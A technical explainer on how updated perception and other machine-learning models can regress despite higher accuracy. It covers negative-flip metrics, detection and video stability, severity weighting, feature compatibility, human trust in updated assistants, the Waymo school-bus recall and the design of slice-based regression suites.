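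A very accurate candidate can have a high BTC even if all its errors are new. Suppose an incumbent gets 9,900 of 10,000 inputs right, and the candidate gets 9,950 right, but its 50 errors are all new. BTC is 9,850 / 9,900, or 99.5%, while BEC is zero. Srivastava and colleagues introduced BEC for this situation, since other components may have learned to compensate for the old errors but not the new ones.

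BEC has the opposite fault, because it can fall when a model improves. If the invented candidate also fixed 200 of the 324 shared misses without adding new misses, BEC would drop from 61.8% to 124 / 324, or 38.3%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) uses negative flip impact, the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips, which equals 1 − BEC.

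All these measures are perfect if the candidate is a copy of the incumbent, so they mean little without the positive flips. They are also linked:

NFR = (1 − BTC) × incumbent's accuracy = (1 − BEC) × candidate's error rate

BTC and BEC describe the same negative flips, so the rates they imply should agree, which provides a useful check on published figures. For the retrained credit-risk classifier, Srivastava and colleagues report a BTC of 94.5%, which implies that about 3.9% of cases were negative flips, and a BEC of 78.3%, which implies 6.4%. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, though both figures are well above zero.

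To compare updates with different error rates, Yan and colleagues divide NFR by the rate they would expect if the two versions made their errors independently:

relative NFR = NFR / (incumbent's accuracy × candidate's error rate)

In the example, relative NFR is 41% for all pedestrians and 78% for wheelchair users, so on wheelchair users the candidate behaves almost like an unrelated detector with the same recall. When Yan and colleagues trained ResNet-18 twice on the same ImageNet data, relative NFR was about 30%.

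Churn counts every changed output, so a successful repair raises it. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) therefore concentrates on negative flips and treats a change from one wrong answer to another as benign. This assumption is doubtful in driving, where mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian could lead to a different manoeuvre from mistaking the cyclist for a signpost. Unlike negative flips, churn can be measured without labels, so a team can run both versions on a large amount of unlabelled footage and pay for labels only where their outputs differ.

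A flip count also gives the same weight to borderline and high-confidence predictions. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that even high-confidence predictions can flip, for instance because of a misleading correlation. Whether a difference such as 28 losses against 8 gains could be due to chance depends on the amount of test data.

### Counting flips in object detection

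Most of this work is on classifiers, which give one answer per image. A detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a confidence score, and engineers must match the boxes to the labelled people before they can mark anything right or wrong.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* uses a common procedure to match predicted boxes to labelled people. It discards boxes that score below a confidence threshold, then takes the rest from the highest score down and matches each to the person it overlaps most. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a match needs an IoU of at least 0.5. A person without a match is a miss, and a box without one is a false positive.

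*Differences in Detection* (2026) matches two detectors' boxes to the same labels and compares the results object by object. This separates the objects that both detectors miss from those that only one misses. When one detector replaces the other, the objects that only one misses are the flips.

A very small change can count as a flip if it crosses a threshold. If a labelled pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and the predicted box is the same size but shifted sideways by x pixels, the IoU is (40 − x) / (40 + x). With an IoU threshold of 0.5, a shift of 13 pixels is a match (0.51) and a shift of 14 pixels is a miss (0.48). If the incumbent's box is off by 13 pixels and the candidate's by 14, the pedestrian counts as a negative flip, although both versions placed a box on them. Similarly, a confidence score that drops from 0.51 to 0.49 causes a negative flip at a confidence threshold of 0.5 but not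 at 0.25.

Repeating the count at several thresholds helps separate these cases from people the candidate doesn't detect at all. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* reports miss rates at confidence thresholds of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The count at the threshold each version will use in service still matters most, because the planner never receives boxes that score below it.

False positives need their own count, because a candidate could avoid most negative flips by reporting far more boxes, many of them wrong. False positives have no natural rate, since nobody can list all the places in an image where a detector correctly reported nothing. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an experimental pedestrian emergency braking system, therefore limits the number of false positives per image. One way to count flips on this measure is to count the images that had no false positive under the incumbent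 and have at least one under the candidate.

Missing labels distort all of these counts. When the candidate detects a real pedestrian whom the annotators overlooked, the matching procedure records a new false positive. It records nothing if the candidate misses an unlabeled pedestrian whom the earlier model detected. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reviewed images from four widely used datasets and found that corrected labels reduced the rate of missing objects by 50% to 72%, with the largest reduction in KITTI, a driving dataset.

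### Flicker across video frames

The same pedestrian appears in many successive frames, so the distribution of misses across frames matters as well as their number. Suppose the current model misses a person in one frame of each of two five-frame clips, while the retrained model misses the person in two frames of the first clip and none of the second. Both miss two frames in ten, so frame-level recall is unchanged even though the misses are now concentrated in one clip.

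A requirement in the SMIRK safety case distinguishes them. In 99% of five-frame sequences filmed at ten frames per second, the detector may miss each pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one frame. The incumbent meets the one-frame limit in both clips, but the candidate exceeds it in the first, which is a negative flip if the models are compared by clip rather than by frame. Counting by clip also prevents one person who stays in view for a long time from contributing dozens of flips.

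A box can also jump around from frame to frame while still counting as a match. This can make a tracker estimate the wrong speed for an object, or make a stationary vehicle appear to be pulling out. *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking* (Zhang and Wang, 2016) proposed an early measure of this instability. *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) developed one for the three-dimensional boxes used in driving. Its Stability Index compares a detector's boxes for the same object in consecutive frames, after removing the object's true motion. The index averages the stability of position, size and heading, then multiplies the result by the stability of the confidence score. A perfectly steady detector scores 100%.

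Wang and colleagues tested 11 detectors on the Waymo Open Dataset. Accuracy and stability were strongly correlated in their vehicle results (about 0.83), although they report no evident correlation between the two. The most accurate detector on vehicles, TransFusion, still scored lower for stability (82.3%) than several less accurate ones.

Their training experiment is better evidence that stability and accuracy can diverge. They fine-tuned a detector to make its predictions more consistent over time. At the most aggressive setting, its stability on pedestrians rose from 68.4% to 73.1%, while its accuracy score fell from 69.5 to 67.8. Milder settings improved both. A comparison of two versions should therefore include stability as well as flips.

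### Weighting flips by severity

Missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane reduces recall as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues use this example to argue for measuring an error by the effort needed to avoid a collision (*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, 2026).

For a missed object, they calculate the hardest braking that the vehicle would have needed at any moment during the miss. If the object is stationary, the required deceleration is

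a = v² / (2(R − vt))

where v is the vehicle's speed, R the distance to the object and t the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. At 10 metres per second, a person 40 metres ahead requires braking at 1.4 m/s², which is gentle. A person 13 metres ahead requires 5 m/s². For a phantom object, they instead add up the speed that the vehicle would lose by braking for nothing. One phantom that lasted 19 seconds would have cost 7.2 metres per second, about 26 km/h, although it never called for hard braking.

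Kaul and colleagues found that between 65% and 93% of the errors on two driving datasets fell below the thresholds they chose for a critical error. A raw flip count may likewise consist mostly of flips with little immediate consequence.

Objects can also be weighted by collision risk. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) weights each object by its distance, its time to collision and whether it is on a collision path, then calculates recall as the detected objects' share of the total weight. *EPSM* (2025) also accounts for how severe the collision would be, using a model built from pedestrian accident data.

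To apply such weights to flips, one sums the weights of the negative flips instead of counting them. This can change which model looks better. If a candidate gains ten people with a weight of 1 each and loses two with a weight of 8 each, it finds eight more people overall, but its weighted total falls by 6.

A weighted total is still an average and can hide a loss on a slice, just as plain recall can. The weights also depend on how the vehicle was moving when it recorded the data. A person the candidate no longer detects at 40 metres in the test footage might be 13 metres away on another day. Weights are therefore more useful for deciding which flips to investigate first than for dismissing the rest. Kaul and colleagues say that their measures cannot replace tests in which the vehicle reacts to what it perceives.

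### Robustness negative flips

A new model can be right on every test image that the old model got right and still be easier to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly to cause an error. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) defines a robustness negative flip as an input on which an attack fails against the old model but succeeds against the new one. The robustness negative flip rate is the fraction of all test inputs that are robustness negative flips.

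The attack is run separately against each model, because an alteration designed to fool one may not fool the other. The measure therefore depends on how strong the attack is. If a weak attack fails against the old model where a stronger one would have succeeded, the result can include a flip that isn't real.

Angioni and colleagues used 2,000 images from CIFAR-10 to compare seven image classifiers trained to resist attacks. The attack could change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. Even when the new model was more robust on average, roughly 2% to 6% of images were robustness negative flips, meaning that the attack failed against the old model but succeeded against the new one. In one update, the attack's success rate fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, yet 6.3% of images became vulnerable.

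Reducing ordinary negative flips can increase robustness negative flips. In one update, a training method designed to prevent ordinary negative flips, but not to preserve robustness, cut the negative flip rate (NFR) from 3.27% to 1.12% and raised the robustness NFR from 5.25% to 40.35%. This was the most extreme of the ten updates tested, but the direction was the same in all ten.

### Compatible predictions and compatible features

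Everything so far concerns a model's final output, but some systems instead use its features, the lists of numbers it computes before giving an answer. *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) treats compatibility of features and compatibility of decisions as separate goals with separate tests.

Image retrieval shows why features matter. A search service stores the features of every picture in its gallery and compares them with the features of a query picture. If a new model produces different features, the service must process the whole gallery again. To avoid this, features from the new model must be comparable with stored features from the old one. In the formal definition, for any two images i and j of the same class,

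d(new_i, old_j) ≤ d(old_i, old_j)

where d is the distance between two sets of features. For images of different classes, the inequality is reversed. The new model must therefore group and separate the old gallery at least as well as the old model did.

Negative flips can also occur partway through an upgrade, and testing only before and after it would miss them. *Hot-Refresh Model Upgrades with Regression-Alleviating Compatible Training in Image Retrieval* (2022) found that accuracy could fall when a service had replaced only 20% of its gallery features. A query encoded by the new model can be closer to the new features of a wrong picture than to the old features of the right one.

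Aligning a new model's features with the old model's does not guarantee compatible predictions. When Yan and colleagues aligned features this way, NFR on ImageNet fell only slightly, from 6.44% to 6.39%.

Networks that perform similarly can also have incompatible features. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained two perception networks for simulated driving that differed only in their random starting weights. Each network had its own decoder, which turned the network's features into a map of the road. The maps scored 0.586 and 0.593 out of 1 for overlap with the true map. Connecting one network to the other's decoder cut the score to 0.203. When a driving policy trained on one network's features received the other's, its driving score fell from 98.58 to 34.91 out of 100.

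## How can a better model make the whole system behave worse?

Engineers build the rest of a driving system around its current perception model. They set the planner's safety margins and write its rules after seeing how that model behaves, including its mistakes, and the people who supervise the system learn where it tends to fail. A more accurate model can make the whole system behave worse if it no longer fits those settings and the supervisors' expectations.

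Suppose the incumbent in the invented example reports every pedestrian as one metre closer than they are. Engineers find that the vehicle stops too far away, so they set the planner to stop two metres short of the reported position, which leaves a real gap of three metres. The candidate reports positions correctly. Tests of the detector alone would show improvement on every measure of position accuracy and no negative flips, but the vehicle would now stop two metres from people instead of three.

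### Rules written for the old model

Srivastava and colleagues describe an example of this problem in receipt checking. A finance department uses an off-the-shelf character-recognition model to read company names on receipts, then compares each name with a list of known fakes. The list includes "G00gle", with zeros in place of the letter o, and "Nlke", with a lower-case l in place of the i. The check works only if the model reads the odd characters exactly as printed. If it reads the zeros as the letter o, the name becomes "Google" and the receipt passes.

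The department then receives the version retrained on partly mislabelled characters, which was more accurate overall but much worse at reading the digit 0 and the lower-case l. Srivastava and colleagues estimated how often each version would misread a fake name from its accuracy on each character, written a₁ for the first character, a₂ for the second, and so on:

chance of misreading = 1 − (a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

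| Name on the list | Old model misreads | New model misreads |
|---|---|---|
| Nlke | 55% | 86.4% |
| G00gle | 85.3% | 99.0% |
| ZUP (imitating 7UP) | 49% | 84.6% |

The published figures imply that the chance of reading the N, k and e in "Nlke" correctly rose from about 58% to 80% with the new model. But the new model misreads the l far more often, and the list depends on that letter.

These figures are calculations, not measurements from a working fraud system. The formula treats errors on different characters as independent and assumes any misreading makes the list fail. The figure for "G00gle" also looks slightly low, since the new model's accuracy on 0 and l implies a misreading rate of at least 99.8%. The old model already missed about half of the fakes or more, so nobody would have relied on it in practice. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the same problem would arise with more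 accurate models.

This kind of failure can happen without mislabelled data. Srivastava and colleagues also describe a recogniser that takes into account how likely each word is. This should help it read smudged receipts, but it would also change "G00gle" to "Google", because the genuine name is far more common. The finance department would then lose its fraud check, even though the supplier would see the recogniser as improved.

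### People who learned when to trust the old model

A person who works with a model also learns its weak spots. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses software to predict which patients will return to hospital. The doctor has learned that its predictions for elderly patients are reliable and no longer checks them. An update raises accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the remaining errors now fall on elderly patients. A driver who supervises a partly automated car is in a similar position.

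In a game built to test the idea, paid online workers inspected objects on an assembly line. An AI assistant called Marvin recommended whether to label each object defective. The worker could accept the recommendation or compute the answer. Computing always gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16.

The game assigned the true labels at random, so nobody could become good at the task itself. Workers could only learn when Marvin made mistakes, which depended on visible features. For instance, it might be wrong about every blue square. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting everything earned nothing on average:

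0.80 × 4 − 0.20 × 16 = 0 cents per object

A worker who knew exactly when to distrust Marvin would accept only the correct 80% and average 3.2 cents.

Each game lasted 150 rounds. After round 75, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%, with errors that differed across three groups of workers. For the first group, the errors followed the same pattern as before. For the second, the new errors were a subset of the old ones, so Marvin might now be wrong only about small blue squares. For the third, Marvin also made errors on objects it had previously got right.

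Teams scored higher after the compatible update, which introduced no new errors. After the incompatible update, they scored lower than they would have if Marvin had stayed at 80% accuracy, because workers had to learn a new pattern of errors.

The payments help explain why new errors cost so much. Suppose a worker has learned the old pattern perfectly and doesn't change habits after the update. If the update adds no errors, the worker still earns 3.2 cents per object, and could earn at most 3.4 by learning the new pattern. If all of the new model's errors fall on objects that the worker trusts it to judge, the average drops to

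0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object

The extra accuracy can therefore add very little compared with the loss from misplaced trust, which can be almost total. This is the worst case, and the size of the loss depends on the steep penalty that Bansal and colleagues chose to imitate high-stakes work.

Team performance settled again after the disruption, so part of the loss may be temporary. But the workers saw the result of every decision, which made relearning fairly easy. Someone supervising a car might see a new kind of error only once in months, and may have little chance to learn from it safely.

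Some negative flips don't matter to the person using the model. Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible with a user if the new model is right wherever the old model was right and the user trusted it. New errors do no harm to the team where the user always checks the answer anyway. Similarly, in software, a detector's new error matters more if the planner relies on the detector alone than if radar would also detect the object.

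Ordinary retraining does little to preserve this kind of trust. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second model was better in every case, but kept only 40% to 76% of the first model's correct answers. Most product updates are smaller changes than a 25-fold increase in data, so the usual loss is probably smaller. Bansal and colleagues also proposed a retraining objective that penalises new errors.

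### Planners trained on the old model's features

In an end-to-end driving system, the planner is often a neural network that receives the perception network's internal features instead of a list of objects, so it depends much more closely on the particular perception network. In the simulated driving study by Li and colleagues, retraining the perception network with a new random seed was enough to make an unchanged driving policy fail.

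Changing the sensors did even more damage. Li and colleagues replaced a perception network that used four cameras and lidar with one that used six cameras and lidar. With its own decoder, the new network produced slightly better maps of the road, scoring 0.601 for overlap with the true map against 0.593 for the old one. But when they connected the new network to the old driving policy, the driving score fell from 98.58 to 15.31, a drop that tests of the maps alone would have missed.

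The study then compared two approaches to restoring the connection. The first retrained the policy and the network that predicts how the scene will change, either from scratch or from their existing weights. The second left both unchanged and inserted a stitcher, a small layer that translates the new features into the form the old policy was trained on.

The linear version of the stitcher needs pairs of features that the old and new networks produce for the same scenes. From 2,048 such pairs, it finds the matrix A and offset b that make

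A × (new features) + b

as close as possible to the old features, by the sum of squared differences. The convolutional version works on a grid of features that covers the scene. At each point, it replaces 32 numbers with 32 weighted sums of them, using the same weights everywhere. Li and colleagues trained those weights for one pass through simulator data, so that the old decoder would draw the correct map from the translated features.

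| Change to perception | Old policy, no repair | Policy retrained | Policy fine-tuned | Linear stitcher | Convolutional stitcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random seed | 34.91 | 99.12 | 96.24 | 96.00 | 98.51 |
| Different sensors | 15.31 | 97.56 | 97.97 | 43.79 | 91.19 |
| Trained on real streets, used in the simulator | 34.76 | 35.10 | 31.35 | 35.63 | 89.88 |

After a change of seed, the linear stitcher recovered almost all of the lost performance. The two networks had evidently learned much the same information about the road but arranged it differently, so the old policy could not use it. The change of sensors required the convolutional stitcher, and the driving score still ended about seven points below the original. Training the convolutional stitcher took 0.91 hours, compared with 22.18 hours for retraining the policy.

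Stitching had its largest advantage in the hardest setting, where it raised the score from 34.76 to 89.88, but this is not an example of a better model breaking a system. The new network was trained on real streets and perceived the simulator poorly. Even with its own decoder, it had a map score of only 0.178 there, compared with 0.501 on real data. The stitcher raised the map score to 0.499, so it must have adapted the features to the simulator as well as matching them to the old policy. The stitcher also learned from labelled maps, while the retrained policy had to learn by driving, which may be why retraining helped so little.

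These driving scores all come from one type of manoeuvre, a right turn without traffic lights followed by a merge into dense traffic, on routes of about 300 metres. They show that a planner can fail badly after a perception update and that a lightweight repair can work, but not that a stitched system is safe in other situations. A developer would therefore still have to test the system as a whole.

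### The Waymo school-bus recall

A 2025 Waymo recall shows how a change to one component can cause problems on public roads through an existing rule. US traffic law generally requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Some Waymo vehicles stopped or slowed for such buses, then drove on too early.

Waymo explains the problem in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo's software had long included features that keep its vehicles from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. The problem appeared only with the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions.

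With the new predictions, a vehicle waiting for a school bus was sometimes classified as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. An existing rule then made it move out of the way, so it drove past the bus. The same rule had been harmless in these encounters before because the earlier prediction method didn't trigger it.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the release that changed behaviour prediction |
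| Mid-September | The release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | In the first known case, a vehicle slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds before the stop arm retracts |
| 25 September to 14 November | Vehicles receive 12 citations that Waymo links to this behaviour |
| October | Waymo engineers investigate a rise in such events, find the cause and develop a fix |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to release the fix outside the normal schedule |
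| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the update on all affected vehicles |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all owned by Waymo, and every one had the update before Waymo filed the report. Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring, and it led to no citation. The company reported no collisions and said that the sensors and software for detecting and avoiding people kept working while its vehicles passed the buses.

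The encounters could still be dangerous. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October after a vehicle with no one at the wheel stopped for a school bus and then drove around it, passing close to students getting off. In Austin, Texas, one vehicle stopped briefly and then started moving again while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

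Waymo says the remedy changed the system to prioritize staying still for a school bus with active signals over getting out of another vehicle's way. The same update included other improvements around school buses, which the recall report does not specify.

The update changed behaviour prediction, not object detection, and nothing in the report suggests that the vehicles failed to detect the buses. It is also unclear from the report whether the new prediction method was more accurate overall, so the case does not prove that a better model made the system worse. It does show that updating one component can trigger a fault in how another component uses its output. A perception update could do the same, for example if a new detector picked up a vehicle waiting behind the car when the old detector had missed it. Developers could overlook this if they assess each component separately in their safety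 argument.

The recall report is unusually useful because it traces the behaviour to a specific change. The *Insurance Journal* article on Tesla's withdrawn version 10.3 gives no cause, so that case cannot serve as a second example.

### Whether the school-bus fix worked

A week after Waymo finished installing the update, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it had developed a fix and planned a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The email mentioned a letter in which the Austin school district listed 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop operating while students were boarding or leaving buses. When Waymo announced the recall on 5 December, it said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

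The incidents continued. The district told CBS News that Waymo had received 20 citations that school year as of 1 December. The district's count had reached 24 by mid-January 2026, according to STN's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to examine whether the company's remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which quotes the opening document, reports that "a majority" of the incidents identified in the earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025. The document omits the total number as confidential.

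Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March". This is consistent with NHTSA's statement if most of the later incidents happened over the winter. But an incident leads to a citation only if someone records and reports it, so there could have been incidents since March that drew no citation.

A majority of incidents after the fix also does not prove that the fix had no effect. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and almost a year then passed before the query. If NHTSA's count covers that whole period, most incidents could have come after the fix even if the weekly number had fallen by three quarters. Judging the fix would require knowing how many stopped school buses the vehicles met before and after it, and how many they passed illegally.

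A comparison with human drivers would need similar figures. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board considered how often people illegally pass school buses, but the recall report gives no rates. The safety researcher Phil Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the available data show Waymo performing far worse than human drivers, and that Waymo has claimed to be improving but not to have reached their level.

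The later incidents may also have had different causes. The fault in the recall report may not have explained all the incidents even before the fix was complete. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, while the Austin district had counted 19 incidents by 20 November. The two counts use different criteria and cover different dates, so the gap is only weak evidence of other causes.

Stronger evidence comes from an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus that was picking up students. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The vehicle was the first to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The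 worker answered "No", and the vehicle drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop.

On this account, the vehicle moved after a person wrongly answered that there was no school bus with active signals, whereas in the recalled behaviour it moved to avoid blocking others. Changing the software's priorities would not prevent that kind of error, because the vehicle had been given false information.

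## What belongs in a regression suite organised by slices?

A regression suite is a fixed, versioned collection of tests that developers run on every candidate version to detect lost performance. In a conventional program, a single failed test usually indicates a fault, but a retrained model would almost never pass if one failed test were enough to reject it. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (2023), which compared successive versions of language models, found that 87.9% of the updates that raised overall accuracy also turned at least one right answer into a wrong one. A suite for a perception model therefore scores whole slices. A candidate fails if its score on any slice falls by more than the tolerance, the largest drop that developers declared acceptable before testing.

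### Where the slices come from

The first slices come from the safety requirements and the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which developers intend the system to drive. If the ODD includes fog, the suite needs a slice of pedestrians in fog, even if no version of the model has ever missed one. Waymo (2022) describes comparing its system's performance in specific weather conditions with its safety targets.

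Hüger used a language model to propose hazards for pedestrian detection in German cities, then reviewed the list by hand. Each slice received a weight in proportion to

severity × exposure × overreliance / detectability

Exposure is how plausible the condition is in the ODD, and detectability is how easily the model should cope with it. Overreliance is the risk that good average results lead people to trust the model too much. The weights were set by judgement rather than measurement, and range from 0.23 for people close to or behind vehicles down to 0.05 for motion blur.

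Hüger dropped one proposed slice, people at crossings, because no simple automatic signal could identify it reliably. That is reasonable in a prototype, but in a real suite, if automatic tags don't work for a slice that matters for safety, it needs hand labels. Tags from a detector can also share the blind spots of the model under test, as Hüger acknowledges. A small pedestrian whom the tagging detector misses may never enter the small-pedestrian slice.

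The weights determined which 200 of 1,000 frames to examine. Of the selected frames, 98.5% belonged to a risk slice and contained a missed pedestrian, compared with 34% of a random selection. But 634 of the 1,000 frames belonged to no slice and could not count as hits, so a random selection would score at most about 37% on average. The 34% came close to that limit because the detector missed most pedestrians everywhere. The weights concentrate effort on the chosen slices, but the experiment cannot show that these were the right slices.

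Other slices come from studying errors. Tesla's team found more than 200 triggers, or signs that a detection needed correcting, while building a dataset for its camera-based system, according to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021). To turn a group of errors into a slice, engineers have to write down what the errors share. The description must be specific enough that they can collect more examples later, such as "people in dark clothing at night" rather than "hard images".

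Every failure that developers have repaired should stay in the suite permanently, because later training can undo the repair. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, Schröder (2026) trained a small language model in three rounds to predict what computer programs print. In the third round, four parallel versions failed 14% to 30% of the test items that their predecessors had answered correctly, although their training data included all of their predecessors' training data. Retraining on the same data with a new random seed also changed dozens of answers from right to wrong and dozens from wrong to right, so part of the loss was due to chance.

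A test for a repaired failure can easily be too narrow, as Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes suggests. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo vehicles drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times in April 2026. The company restricted freeway driving until it had put mitigations in place. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Every driverless vehicle had a software remedy by 29 June.

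Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. Waymo then stopped its freeway trips nationwide. The autumn incidents could be old failures returning or cases the remedy never covered, and the dates alone don't show which. But a test built only from the Phoenix ramps would not have covered vehicles driving between cones.

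A regression suite needs slices similar to the repaired one. Some should vary the condition, such as cones without signs, signs without cones, or a police roadblock. Others should test for the opposite error. Waymo's June remedy makes a vehicle slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, so the suite should check for needless braking in open lanes with a few stray cones. Developers should also include slices where the model relies on the same cues as in the repaired one, and objects whose detection scores were already close to the threshold.

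Combinations of conditions need their own tests, because a model can do well at night and in rain separately but fail on a wet road at night, where headlights reflect. These slices quickly run short of data. If 12% of pedestrians appear at night and 6% in rain, and the two are independent, only about 72 of 10,000 pedestrians appear in both. Ten conditions make 45 pairs and 120 triples, so engineers have to choose the combinations in which one hazard plausibly makes another worse.

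A random sample of ordinary driving can reveal harm that nobody anticipated. It also gives the suite's best estimate of average performance, because the other slices deliberately over-represent difficult cases. But it contains too few examples of rare conditions to replace those slices.

For each slice, developers should record the definition, owner, metric, tolerance, sample size and reason for inclusion. The owner investigates failures and keeps the definition up to date. After its night repair, the invented detector might have a suite like this:

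| Slice | Reason for inclusion | Metric | Tolerance | Sample size | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users within 80 metres | Safety requirement | Recall | 2 points | 2,000 people | Pedestrian team |
| People in dark clothing at night | Error analysis | Recall | 2 points | 2,000 people | Night team |
| People crouching beside parked cars | Failure repaired earlier | Recall | 2 points below the best past version | 2,000 new people, plus the original cases | Pedestrian team |
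| People at night in rain | Intersection | Recall | 2 points | 2,000 people | Night team |
| People at dusk | Near the repaired slice | Recall | 2 points | 2,000 people | Night team |
| Posts and bins at night | Near the repaired slice | False positives per image | 0.01 more | 10,000 images | Night team |
| Random driving | Unanticipated harm | Recall | 1 point | 10,000 people | Release team |

The numbers are illustrative, and a smaller tolerance takes more data to test. Comparing crouching people with the best past version catches gradual losses.

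### Keeping the tests valid

The images that revealed a failure are the natural test of whether it has been fixed, but they have usually been added to the training set by the time the model is retested. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed's report on Tesla's 2021 account of its methods, engineers turned wrong predictions into unit tests, added similar examples to the training data and retrained, repeating the process seven times. NVIDIA, which made the processors for Tesla's training computer, says that the network ran through the collected scenarios repeatedly until it made no mistakes. A perfect score on clips used in training shows that the network has learned those clips, but not that it will detect a different person in the same situation.

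A test built from a model's past failures is biased even if the model never trains on them. Schröder built an exam from 889 items that the original model had failed in four attempts. When tested again, the model got 12 right. After one round of training, the four new versions got between 92 and 131 right. But on a fresh exam of 2,340 items, chosen without regard to the model's mistakes, average accuracy rose only from 8.3% to 8.7%. Scores on the first exam could rise a lot but barely fall, because the original model had got only 12 items right.

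A regression suite needs two sets of examples for each repaired failure. The original cases show whether the known errors stay fixed. To measure how well the repair works across the slice, engineers also collect new examples that fit the slice's definition, regardless of whether a model gets them right.

Schröder also kept the exam in a separate program that excluded items matching the training data and returned only totals to the training process. The matching ignored comments and spacing, but it could still miss an item that had the same structure as a training example and different inputs.

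Near-copies are a bigger problem in video. A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 108,000 images an hour (Zhu, Ungrupulithaya and colleagues, 2026, *AdaptAV*), and successive frames often show almost the same scene. Zhu and colleagues train on only some of the frames, partly because a network trained on all of them may memorise the images.

Near-copies can also make test results look too good. If engineers assign a random 10% of frames to the test set and the rest to training, only 1% of test frames (0.1 × 0.1) will have both neighbours in the test set. The other 99% will have at least one adjacent frame in the training set. Engineers can avoid this by keeping each recording entirely in one set. Separating recordings by place and date also helps, since a vehicle may pass the same parked cars twice.

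Labels change too. When annotators correct labels or engineers redefine a slice, they have to score the incumbent again.

In the invented example, the incumbent finds 180 of 200 wheelchair users and the candidate finds 160. Suppose annotators add 20 people they had overlooked, and each version finds ten of them. On the corrected labels, the incumbent's recall is 190 / 220, or 86.4%, and the candidate's is 170 / 220, or 77.3%, a loss of 9.1 points. Comparing the candidate's new score with the incumbent's old score of 90% would overstate the loss as 12.7 points. Stored outputs are enough to recalculate these scores, but scoring the incumbent on new images requires a copy that still runs.

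### Recorded data, simulation and silent running

With recorded footage, both versions receive the same images, so engineers can count flips directly. But the footage shows only what the cameras saw on the path the vehicle took. If the candidate would have made the vehicle brake earlier, the later frames no longer match what the cameras would have seen.

*Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied a related problem in models that operate desktop software. A visual skill is a program that controls where the model looks before it clicks, for instance by zooming in on part of the screen. When the model changes, developers need to know whether each skill still helps. Rerunning a skill takes two to four model requests per task, while replay takes only one because the new model reads the views that the old model chose.

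Replay was wrong mainly when the old model had zoomed in on the wrong area. In 4% to 18% of tasks, depending on the setting, none of the old model's zoomed views contained the target. The new model clicked correctly in at most 9% of these tasks when it used the old views, but in 21% to 45% when it chose its own.

No skill clearly changed from helpful to harmful or the reverse, so the study could not test the case that matters most. It did find one skill that appeared to make no difference on the tasks used to decide whether to keep it, but reduced accuracy by 10.4 points in other applications. A driving suite recorded on a few streets could mislead developers in the same way.

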